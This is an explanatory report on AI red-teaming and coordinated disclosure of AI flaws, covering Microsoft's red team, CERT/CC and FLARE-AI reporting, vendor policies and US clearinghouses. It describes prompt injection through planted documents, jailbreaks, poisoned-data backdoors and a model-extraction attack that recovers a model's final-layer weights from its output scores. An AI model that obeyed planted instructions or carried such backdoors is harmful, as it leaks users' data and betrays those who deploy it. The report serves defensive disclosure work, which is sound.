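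Examining an entire organization is a task with no obvious end. Feffer and colleagues had already found that vague goals led testers to do whatever was easiest, and this could be a bigger problem for a team told to examine an organization than for one told to break a chatbot. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* would be easier to act on if it included a procedure for choosing what to examine. One option could be the kind of hazard analysis SEI researchers tried in their drone wargame, which works backward from a short list of losses.

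Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, has tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws eight lessons from that work. The team aims to imitate real attacks on complete products instead of scoring models on fixed tests. It found that attackers seldom need mathematics like the gradient calculations in academic papers, because simple tricks often work.

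One of its cases involved a familiar kind of software flaw. An AI application for processing video used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and an attacker could have exploited the old flaw by uploading a doctored file. Testing the model alone would not have revealed it. This is the kind of finding Sinha and colleagues have in mind, and it shows that at least one large AI red team was already doing what they recommend.

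The same Microsoft team examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. Its framework for describing a test covers ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as attackers. So Microsoft put both kinds of work in one team and made the testers specify each time whom they were imitating. That seems better than trying to settle which discipline has the right to the term "red-teaming".

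SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft research highlights the need for human expertise in AI red teaming* (2025) stresses another of Microsoft's lessons, that automation can widen a search but cannot replace human judgment. A program can send a chatbot thousands of messages, but someone who understands suicidal people must decide whether its reply to a suicidal user was acceptable. Microsoft tested its own products and chose which cases to publish, so the lessons do not show how often its team missed something.

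### Testing a model's own hacking skills

Red-teamers look for ways to attack an AI system. In 2024, the SEI and OpenAI published advice on the related question of how to measure a language model's ability to attack or defend other systems. After OpenAI approached the institute, SEI researchers Jeff Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Samuel Perl wrote *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks* with Joel Parish and Girish Sastry of OpenAI.

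At the time, people often judged models by their answers to exam questions. A preliminary study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, did very well on a common exam for penetration testers. Gennari and colleagues thought such results could be misleading because the job takes more than recalling facts. Someone breaking into a network has to choose a target, try something, interpret an unhelpful error message and try something else. A model may also have seen the exam questions during training.

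The paper made 14 recommendations, according to OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity*. One was to estimate the best and worst cases instead of giving a single score. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on one attempt in five. If the first failure sets off an alarm, an attacker using the model has a 20% chance of success. If nobody is watching and the attempts are independent, an attacker using the same model has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

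Gennari and colleagues also advised evaluators to test several current models before drawing general conclusions, and to make clear whether they were measuring capability or risk. Capability is what the model can do. To judge risk, an evaluator also needs a threat model, which describes who would use the AI model, against whom, and what those users could already do without it.

The advice remains more relevant than the model that prompted it. By January 2026, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) had built an AI agent that reconstructs complex cyberattacks so that defenders can practice against them. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that the agent does in minutes what used to take weeks. According to IBM's *GPT-Red*, OpenAI used its internal red-teaming tool, GPT-Red, to make GPT-5.6 Sol harder to attack. Such automation could make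 red-teaming available to organizations that could never afford a human team, though attackers can also automate their work.

Evidence of real misuse has also replaced some of the guesswork of 2024. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. The analysis covers only accounts that one company caught, but it cast doubt on the practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use. This is a practical reason to keep measurements of skill separate from estimates of risk.

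## What AI cases taught about disclosure, and the dispute over "flaws", 2024 to 2025

A red team that finds a weakness in another company's model has to report it to someone who can act on it. By 2024 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had handled several AI reports using a process built for ordinary software, and its staff were writing down what they had learned. Other researchers wanted a broader process that would also accept reports of biased or harmful answers not caused by an attacker.

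On March 26, 2024, Allen Householder, the lead author of the CERT/CC's disclosure guide, opened a discussion titled *CVD for AI/ML* on the guide's development page (ahouseholder, 2024). Householder suggested making AI a special topic in the guide, like the existing material on internet-connected devices, and building on the SEI's 2020 thought experiment about CVE IDs. The CERT/CC then wrote a white paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, and Householder proposed revising it to fit the guide. This plan reflects the SEI's general position that AI cases need additional advice but can go through the existing process.

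### Where AI cases strain the process

A coordinator's first job is to contact the vendor, and an AI system may have several. Suppose one company developed the model that helps the Army depot's mechanics order parts, a second hosts it, and a third, the integrator, connected it to the depot's library of manuals. If a document with hidden instructions makes the model leak repair records, the developer could retrain the model to resist such instructions, the host could filter requests, and the integrator could limit what the model may read and send. Each could also reply that fixing the problem is another company's job.

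The reporter may not even know who the three companies are. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) recommends that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or tell researchers which model they use. The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Developers therefore want to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, as well as its name, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), but most reporting forms collect only the name.

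The next step is to confirm the report, which is difficult when a model's answers vary. A single wrong answer proves little, because people expect a model to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. The filter's owner learns almost nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may only mean that the filter needs new training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter.

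The CERT/CC had handled a report of that kind in 2019, when the security company Skylight Cyber showed how to alter malicious programs so that Cylance's malware detector would let them through. The CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, but the flaw received no CVE ID.

Cylance's customers could tell which version of the detector they had, but users of an online chatbot usually cannot tell which version of the model they are using. If a jailbreak stops working a week after someone reports it, the vendor may have repaired the model, or an unrelated update may have changed its answers. CSET had asked reporters to supply working demonstrations, but a demonstration against a changing service needs to be dated and repeated many times, with a count of how often the attack worked.

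It is equally hard to tell when the vendor has finished the repair. Users could install an update for the Keras flaw, but retraining a chatbot or filtering its requests may not remove a jailbreak. If a jailbreak fails 100 times out of 100 after retraining, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time.

A coordinator could therefore treat a model's repair as a reduction in risk, and ask the vendor how large the reduction is and what else limits the damage. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, later gave similar advice in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026). The paper identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI, finds that many can be only partly patched, and recommends managing some as structural risks,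 through monitoring and limits on what the system can do.

The CERT/CC counts a jailbreak as a violation of a chatbot's security policy, but some vendors do not consider it a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues quote Google's two reasons for rejecting such reports: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and it may be impossible to prevent completely.

The first reason is sound if someone gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, but weaker if the chatbot helps its user write malicious software, because the victims will be other people. The second reason is irrelevant, since Spectre, the family of processor flaws, has CVE IDs even though it has no general fix.

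Microsoft set a clearer rule in its bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cattell and colleagues report that the program excluded prompt injection unless the attack reached other users' privileged information. An analyst can apply that rule without deciding how offensive an answer is. But the rule also excludes the malicious software, so it measures the danger to Microsoft's other customers better than the danger to the public.

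### The case for disclosing "flaws"

Cattell and colleagues argue that handling vulnerabilities better would still leave out much of what goes wrong with AI. They cite the CVE program, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many reports of bias do not fit this definition. The researchers therefore propose adding the term "flaw" for any unexpected behavior outside a model's defined intent and scope, and handling flaws through a parallel process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

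Intent is the system's purpose and how well it should perform. A malware detector's intent might include a false alarm rate of no more than 0.001, and an image generator's might include pictures free of demographic bias. Scope sets the limits, including known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year. The vendor would publish both in an extended model card.

Model cards already describe many models, but the extended card would cover the whole system. This matters when other software makes up for a model's weakness. For example, a language model's card might state that the model can produce hate speech, while the card for a chatbot built on it states that a filter blocks such speech. If the filter fails, the chatbot has a reportable flaw, even though the model is behaving as its card describes.

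A report would then go through these steps:

1. The reporter submits inputs, the outputs they produced and an explanation of how these contradict the card. One example can be enough.
2. The vendor checks whether the examples support the report, then decides whether the behavior is in scope and violates the intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
3. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. The panel can examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the reporter.
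4. If the report succeeds, the examples become an automatic test, which is repeated as the model changes in case the flaw returns.

The panel is the largest departure from the CERT/CC's practice. When Google disputed the Keras vulnerability, the CERT/CC published the objection alongside its own finding and let readers judge. A panel would help most when a dispute depends on private data, because readers cannot judge it themselves. Cattell and colleagues point out that the CVE program already hears appeals and that bounty companies mediate between researchers and vendors.

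A vendor judged by a card that it writes itself can avoid flaws by promising very little. Musser and colleagues had already warned that, without established norms, organizations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their own systems. Cattell and colleagues partly address the problem of cards that promise little with a "common use" clause. If enough people adopt a general-purpose model for a purpose that its card does not mention, that purpose becomes part of the scope. The clause depends on a threshold that they leave open, as "X% of users or Y number of deployments", and usually only the company would have the figures needed to check it.

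The disagreement with the SEI is smaller than the new terms suggest. Cattell and colleagues criticize the CVE definition of a vulnerability, which is narrower than the CERT/CC's. The CERT/CC's definition covers violations of any explicit or implicit security policy. Longpre and colleagues later defined a flaw in nearly the same words, but also included policies on safety and other undesirable effects. Avijit Ghosh, one of the three proponents of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, and Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI both worked on that 2026 paper.

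In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Sven Cattell also presented the proposal as an adaptation, describing its changes as the minimum needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. Cattell added that the paper had not discussed the drawbacks, mostly because the process was untested, and that the second Generative Red Team, a public testing event, would try parts of the process.

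### A biased loan adviser

Suppose a bank's website uses a language model to advise customers about loans. A researcher sends it 400 requests that are identical except for the customer's name. Half the names are common in one ethnic group and half in another. The model recommends the bank's most expensive loan to 60 of the 200 customers in the first group (30%) and 36 of the 200 in the second (18%). The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

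If the researcher had sent only 40 requests and counted six expensive recommendations out of 20 against four out of 20, the margin of error would have been about 27 points, far more than the 10-point difference. Whoever receives the report needs to know enough statistics to tell such a result from that of the larger test.

Under the CERT/CC's definition, an analyst would ask whether the model lets someone violate a security policy. The bank presumably has a policy against discrimination, but that is not a security policy, and nobody has attacked anything, so the analyst could reasonably reject the report.

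But if a dishonest loan broker had poisoned the training data to produce the same advice, the case would clearly belong with the CERT/CC. The researcher sees only the advice and cannot tell which happened. A reporting channel that accepts only known security problems will therefore miss some attacks. This is a good reason to also accept reports that fall outside the definition and sort them afterward, which an existing coordinator could do.

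Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would handle the report better, provided the bank promises equal treatment in its card. The 400 requests and answers would be the evidence. If the bank replied that the researcher's invented customers were unlike its real ones, the panel could check the bank's records without releasing them. If the bank's card didn't mention bias, the researcher would have to rely on the common-use clause. If the bank had bought the model from a developer that disclaimed all responsibility for financial advice in its card, the flaw would be the bank's alone, even if every bank using that model had the same problem.

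Neither approach deals well with the embargo. With biased loan advice, there is no attacker to withhold the information from, and the customers being steered toward expensive loans would benefit from knowing immediately. A short delay could still be fair to the bank, since a mistaken accusation of discrimination is hard to take back. But the delay would be for checking the evidence, and it should end when the check does, even if the bank has no fix ready.

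The example supports Cattell and colleagues' view of what people should be able to report and the SEI's view of who could receive the reports. The CERT/CC already has a form, a confidential platform and experience with companies that blame one another, but it would need people who understand lending and discrimination. It could not order the bank to change its model, and neither could a panel of adjudicators unless the bank had agreed to be bound by its decision. A financial regulator might be able to order the change, so some reports of this kind should probably go to a regulator as well.

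### What 264 vendors accept

Most reports go directly to vendors, without a coordinator, so much of this depends on the vendors' own rules. Piao and colleagues studied those rules at 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from lists in nine categories kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies.

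Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also used archived copies of the policies to trace 205 changes between 2018 and August 2025.

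They found that 36% of the companies had no public way to report a vulnerability of any kind. Another 40% paid for reports, about 16% accepted them without paying, and the rest gave little more than an email address. Companies that develop models were the most likely to mention AI, and 48% of them did.

The researchers then grouped the companies by their attitude to AI reports, calling 46 proactive, 115 silent and 103 restrictive. "Restrictive" is a misleading label, because 96 of those 103 had no reporting channel and only seven had explicitly refused AI reports. One of the seven, the travel site Tripadvisor, was the first company in the study to mention AI in its policy, when it excluded such reports in December 2018.

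Where policies did mention AI, their treatment depended heavily on the type of problem:

| Problem | Mentions as accepted | Mentions as excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
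| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The numbers are so small that two or three companies changing their minds would change some of the percentages considerably, but the order is still informative. Vendors readily accept a report if it describes a familiar security failure, such as one customer reading another's data, whether or not a model was involved. This supports the SEI's view that many AI cases fit the existing process.

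Vendors' reasons for excluding a problem were much like the difficulties in the CERT/CC's cases. Eight said such reports showed too little harm, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that the behavior could not be reproduced reliably, and two that they had no way to patch it. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behavior are a poor fit for bounties because nobody can fix them one by one. It accepted reports about them through a separate channel but did not pay for them.

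A separate channel may work well, but reports sent to it can also go unanswered. Piao and colleagues recommend further research into which department receives the reports. A data scientist who gets a report about a model may be able to retrain it but have no experience with embargoes or with warning other companies.

The study also gives Cattell and colleagues some support. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, which probably overstates the share of problems that the public can see, because an attacker who quietly copies a model seldom makes the news. Even so, the gap is so large that the loan researcher would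 usually have nowhere to send the report.

Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track reports of this kind and share data with outside researchers, but they do not conclude that vendors should pay for the reports. The travel company Skyscanner has gone further and publishes a sample query to help people test its AI for bias under its ordinary disclosure policy. This shows that a company can include bias in its disclosure policy without a new institution.

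Policies that do not mention AI vulnerabilities are harder to interpret. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had such a policy, yet it had patched a vulnerability that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Some of the 115 companies with such policies may therefore accept AI reports in practice. The study could not count them or examine the terms of private bounty programs.

### Protection for the people who report

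Researchers also need to know that reporting a flaw will not get them sued. In 2025 a group that included McIlvenny published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which followed a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. The paper called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs at AI companies and legal protection for outside researchers.

The security industry welcomed the proposals. Cohen and Sherrets wrote in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne had used the workshop to promote adapting cybersecurity's methods to security and other flaws in AI. Bugcrowd praised a proposed Disclosure Coordination Center and compared it to the coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Both companies' business is running bounty programs, so they would gain from more disclosure, but they also know from experience what discourages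 people from reporting.

One deterrent is the terms of service that every user must accept. Bugcrowd quotes a warning that these may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. In the loan example, the researcher might break the bank's rules just by using a program to send the 400 requests, but 40 typed by hand would not have been enough to show the bias. The proposed remedy is for companies to define what testing they allow and to exempt from liability any researcher who stays within those limits.

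Piao and colleagues found such a promise, known as a safe harbor, in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Only about one vendor in five offered it when companies with no policy are included. The promise protects a researcher only from the company that makes it. Someone testing the bank's adviser could still face a complaint from the model's developer or the cloud company that hosts it.

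### Which flaws belong in a catalog?

Accepting a report does not settle whether the flaw should have a public identifier. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE ID for a vulnerability in a machine learning model, the one for Proofpoint's email filter. Two years later, Cattell and colleagues counted two machine learning CVE IDs. The Keras flaw also had a CVE ID by then, so the count depends on whether the software that loads a model is considered part of machine learning.

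NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the software should have the identifier. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. In its view, a model that leaks training data or misreads an altered stop sign is working as designed, and the application around it should have controlled access or caught the misleading input.

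The second question is useful, because an administrator learns nothing from an ID that applies to every model. That was also the main problem with giving gradient descent a CVE ID in 2020. The first is less convincing. NVIDIA compares a model to a database, which is not at fault if a careless application passes it an attacker's commands. But programmers can reliably keep commands and data apart in a database, and nobody can do that in a language model. Telling the application's developer to detect every malicious prompt makes them responsible for something they have no reliable way to do.

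NVIDIA, which publishes its own models, allows one exception for a particular model file in which someone has planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, because users could look for that file and stop using it. By the same logic, a file altered with Concept-ROT, the SEI's attack that uses a topic as a trigger, could qualify, although the attacker changes the model after training. The biased loan adviser would not qualify unless an investigation found that someone had poisoned it.

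RAND's analysis supports the concern about poisoned data but not the idea that models are rarely at fault. Alhajjar and colleagues rate training data as the greatest overall risk among the parts of a generative AI system they examined, because a weakness planted there can spread to every product that uses the model. They trace many other vulnerabilities to the model's design and what its developers trained it to do. Like the SEI, they want these weaknesses integrated into existing vulnerability management, but in July 2026 they were still calling for clear criteria for classifying them.

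## A shared reporting platform and a strained disclosure system, 2026

A jailbreak that works on chatbots from eight companies should be reported to all eight, but until 2026 a reporter had to write to each company separately or persuade a coordinator to do it. In July 2026, researchers released Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), an open-source website that turns one description of an AI flaw into a standard report and can send it to everyone concerned, including the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Coordinators were already under strain because people were using AI to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software faster than anyone could check and repair them.

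### Who built FLARE-AI

Shayne Longpre of MIT, Elaine Zhu of Northeastern University, Carson Ezell of Harvard and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face led the project. The SEI played a smaller, practical role. Carnegie Mellon University credits Greg Strom, an SEI software engineer, with connecting FLARE-AI to VINCE, the CERT/CC's case platform. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, advised the team on adapting cybersecurity reporting practices. The project followed up on the call for standard flaw reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors. Longpre and Appel (2025) announced that paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

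Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared what they received with other organizations. The number of fields ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE's. Only the CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, which a coordinator needs to know before setting an embargo. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

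Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and four worked for coordination bodies, including two at the CERT/CC. The experts saw demonstrations of prototypes and answered questions about them, and security researchers also used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found. Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and 17 to 30 fields in total, depending on the reporter's answers.

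The team also changed some of the form's wording. For example, it renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" because the original name seemed to make reporters admit to wrongdoing. The form is meant for anyone, but the consultation covered specialists, mostly from North America and Europe, so it can't show whether an ordinary chatbot user could complete the form.

### From a web form to a vulnerability note

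Suppose a researcher finds a new jailbreak that makes several companies' chatbots help write malicious software. A report through FLARE-AI would take this route:

1. The form asks whether the flaw has already done harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because merely possessing such evidence can be a crime. The jailbreak could be misused but has harmed no one so far, so it becomes a vulnerability report.
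2. The researcher names the affected chatbots, describes the flaw and its possible effects, and can add steps for reproducing it, evidence and plans for publication.
3. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organizations' software can read and suggests recipients. The researcher can send it to some or all of them, or just download it.
4. If the researcher selects the CERT/CC, the report goes to VINCE. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, a report submitted through the center's own form gets a tracking number and stays "pending" while coordinators decide whether to accept it and ask any questions they have.
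5. Staff from the CERT/CC and AISIRT review the report and, if it merits a case, arrange disclosure with the companies. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* explains that each company then submits its status and a statement, which only the coordinators can see before publication unless the company chooses to share them.
6. The CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note, assigns a CVE ID, or both.

McIlvenny expects the fifth step to add the most, because a reporter who spots a problem in one model rarely checks whether other vendors' products have the same weakness. The last step is less certain for a jailbreak, because the CERT/CC's 2025 note on the eight chatbots listed no CVE ID and FLARE-AI does not settle whether such a flaw should have one.

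FLARE-AI also accepts reports that the CERT/CC would probably reject. The researcher who found that a bank's AI adviser steered one ethnic group toward expensive loans could file a "hazard" report, or an "incident" report if real customers had been harmed, and send it to a public database such as the AI Incident Database. But FLARE-AI's recipients are all AI developers, coordinators or databases, so the researcher might still have to find the right person at the bank.

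### What the file can and cannot do

The file uses JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information and links it to related records. If a report names a model, the software can look up its developer and add it to the list of recipients. The reports are also compatible with the formats that the CERT/CC, CISA and the CVE program use.

The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper concerns an attack that copied part of OpenAI's models through their public interface. A language model's last layer computes

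z = Wh

where h is a list of d numbers that represents the text so far, W is a table of parameters with d columns and a row for every word or word fragment the model knows, and z is the list of resulting scores. An attacker who collects thousands of these score lists will find that no more than d of them are independent, and that all the others are combinations of those. Counting the independent ones therefore reveals d, which was 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. Further calculation recovered the table W itself with very little error.

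The sample also shows how a well-formed report can mislead. Its description concerns ada and babbage, but the affected-system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo. The report records that harm has already occurred, although it also records that the flaw was found through testing. It would still reach the right company, but an analyst who relied on these fields might test the wrong model and look for victims who may not exist.

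Short reports create more work for the CERT/CC. Its own form has 13 required fields, more than twice as many as FLARE-AI's, so a minimal FLARE-AI report will often leave out something the coordinators normally require. Because contact details are optional, they may not be able to ask the reporter for it.

Sending a report to many organizations at once does not coordinate their responses. If eight companies and the CERT/CC receive the jailbreak on the same day, each may set its own deadline, and the first to publish ends the embargo for the rest. The design reduces this risk by giving incident databases only public information while developers get the technical details. Someone must still persuade the companies to agree on a date, a job the CERT/CC did by hand in 2025.

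FLARE-AI does not keep copies of the reports, which is sensible because a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a target for theft. But this is hard to reconcile with other features in the paper, such as letting recipients retrieve past reports and export them in bulk, because somebody would have to store those reports.

At its release on July 1, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Carnegie Mellon University says VINCE is one of the connected routes. Neither the university nor FLARE-AI's developers give usage figures, and Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI's main achievement so far is getting developers, database operators and coordinators to help design a common format.

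### More reports than people can check

FLARE-AI is for flaws in AI systems, but most of the pressure on the disclosure system comes from people using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. In July 2026 a senior White House official called the increase a "step function" change, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* reports that submissions to the company's bug-reporting platform rose 92% in a year, that serious findings also increased, and that repairs lagged far behind. HackerOne sells help with handling reports, so it gains from describing the problem as urgent. Not every submission identifies a new vulnerability, since some may be duplicates or wrong, but staff have to read each one to find out.

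A backlog can grow quickly when reports arrive faster than a team can check them. If a team receives 100 reports a week and can check only that many, a 92% increase without new staff would leave 92 unchecked every week, or nearly 4,800 in a year. Invalid reports written by a language model make this worse because they take much less effort to produce than to disprove. If an engineer needs two hours to show that a plausible report is false, 50 such reports a week would occupy two and a half people full-time.

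Security researchers who tested FLARE-AI also feared that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts would flood it. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, not just their wording. An easier form could bring in even more reports, and sending each one to eight companies means eight teams may have to check it. On the other hand, structured reports are easier for software to compare. Requiring evidence and steps to reproduce the flaw would also expose many false reports, but FLARE-AI makes those fields optional.

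US agencies have responded by being more selective. In April 2026 NIST decided to analyze only priority entries in its National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts had traditionally added a severity score, a weakness type and a list of affected products to the CVE program's records. A flaw in a little-known AI tool may now get a CVE ID without these details, and automatic scanners that depend on the product list could miss it.

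In August, NIST asked for public comments on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes meant to rebuild the wider system around CVE. In September, CISA ended its weekly roundups of new vulnerabilities to focus on helping organizations decide which ones matter, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*.

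This favors the approach behind the CERT/CC's decision trees, which give an instruction instead of a score. The trees can reduce the number of urgent repairs, but someone still has to check the same number of reports first.

According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA now tells federal agencies in a directive that the CVE list is not comprehensive and that they should also fix vulnerabilities missing from it. In 2020, SEI researchers had worried that a machine learning flaw without a CVE ID might never reach an administrator's to-do list. In principle, the directive makes agencies less dependent on CVE IDs when deciding what to fix, but administrators still need some way to learn about a flaw without one.

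### The federal clearinghouse

President Trump ordered a more ambitious response on June 2, 2026. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would keep organizations from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which repairs come first, and help distribute the patches.

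The administration launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. Officials told CyberScoop that Gold Eagle would use advanced commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws.

Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that outside experts thought the government had promised too much but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Ranking flaws is probably more useful than finding more of them, which would add to the backlog.

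Companies also have reasons not to share their vulnerabilities. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by doing so. The concern is understandable, since the Treasury manages the clearinghouse and also houses one of the main bank regulators. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* likewise says the program's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share what it finds.

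The order does not mention the CERT/CC, but the SEI seems to have been involved in the clearinghouse from the start. White House officials said they had worked with the institute on a new platform to receive outside reports of vulnerabilities found with AI. CyberScoop calls the platform the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, the full name of VINCE, but abbreviates it as "VINTS". The officials may have meant VINCE-NT, the successor that CISA opened two months later.

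Carnegie Mellon University suggests another role for FLARE-AI and the CERT/CC, as part of the clearinghouse's reporting process. The CERT/CC would be most useful when a scan finds the same flaw in many vendors' products, because it has long experience getting competitors to agree on a disclosure date. It could also handle flaws in AI models themselves, since the order concerns software vulnerabilities and does not cover weaknesses that nobody can patch.

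### CISA takes over its own cases

CISA paid for VINCE and used it from 2020, while the CERT/CC hosted it. On September 17, 2026, CISA opened VINCE – New Technology (VINCE-NT), which it owns and manages. Poireault (2026) reports in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that the agency promised a simpler form, better sorting of reports and more automation in publishing advisories. CISA planned to move its active cases within weeks and leave the old ones in VINCE.

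The growth in AI-found vulnerabilities did not prompt the change. CISA gave public notice of its own disclosure platform in October 2024, and the White House budget office approved the plan in February 2026, according to *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

VINCE-NT could show companies' status more clearly than the CERT/CC's notes do. In the LeftoverLocals case, the label "not affected" covered both companies that had found no problem and one that never replied. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) describes status information that is more specific and closer to the standard formats for advisories and CVE records. French asked CISA how the new system's security and automation worked but had received no answer by publication.

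The original VINCE remains open. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, people may still contact the center there, but all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT after November 17. CERT/CC published its note on Mac file names the day before that deadline, two months after VINCE-NT opened, so it was still handling large cases of its own. The notice does not mention FLARE-AI, so a reporter who uses FLARE-AI's link to VINCE cannot assume that CISA will act on the report.

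### Who pays

Infosecurity Magazine reported on April 17, 2025, that CISA had kept the CVE program going with a last-minute contract extension. The episode showed that vendors, scanners and coordinators around the world relied on identifiers paid for through one US government contract. A year later, the magazine reported that CISA wanted AI companies to play a bigger role in the program and that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was seeking top-level status in it. Having more participants would spread the work but would not necessarily spread the cost.

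The CERT/CC's position has also become less certain. The SEI's 2025 contract with the Defense Department has a high ceiling but does not guarantee money for any one group. CISA is still listed as the sponsor on the CERT/CC's reporting form, but it no longer needs the center to host its platform. CISA has not said publicly how much it will pay for the CERT/CC's own casework after the move. If it pays less, the CERT/CC would have to find another sponsor or turn down more reports, at a time when FLARE-AI has begun to make AI flaws easier to report.

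### One coordinator or several

By late 2026, a report about an AI flaw could pass through several bodies:

| Body | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Turns a description of an AI flaw into a standard report and passes it on | Does not check the report |
| CERT/CC and AISIRT | Review reports in the original VINCE, bring vendors together and publish vulnerability notes | Cannot order a repair |
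| CISA | Handles cases in VINCE-NT and funds the CVE program | Acts only on reports sent through its own platform |
| CVE program | Gives vulnerabilities their public identifiers | Does not cover every vulnerability |
| National Vulnerability Database | Adds severity scores and other analysis | Priority entries only |
| Gold Eagle | Coordinates scanning and repair of software with AI's help | Depends on voluntary cooperation |

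Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center, does part of CISA's work. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how the laboratory's analysts check whether a vulnerability is new, open a case and connect the researcher with the vendor. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

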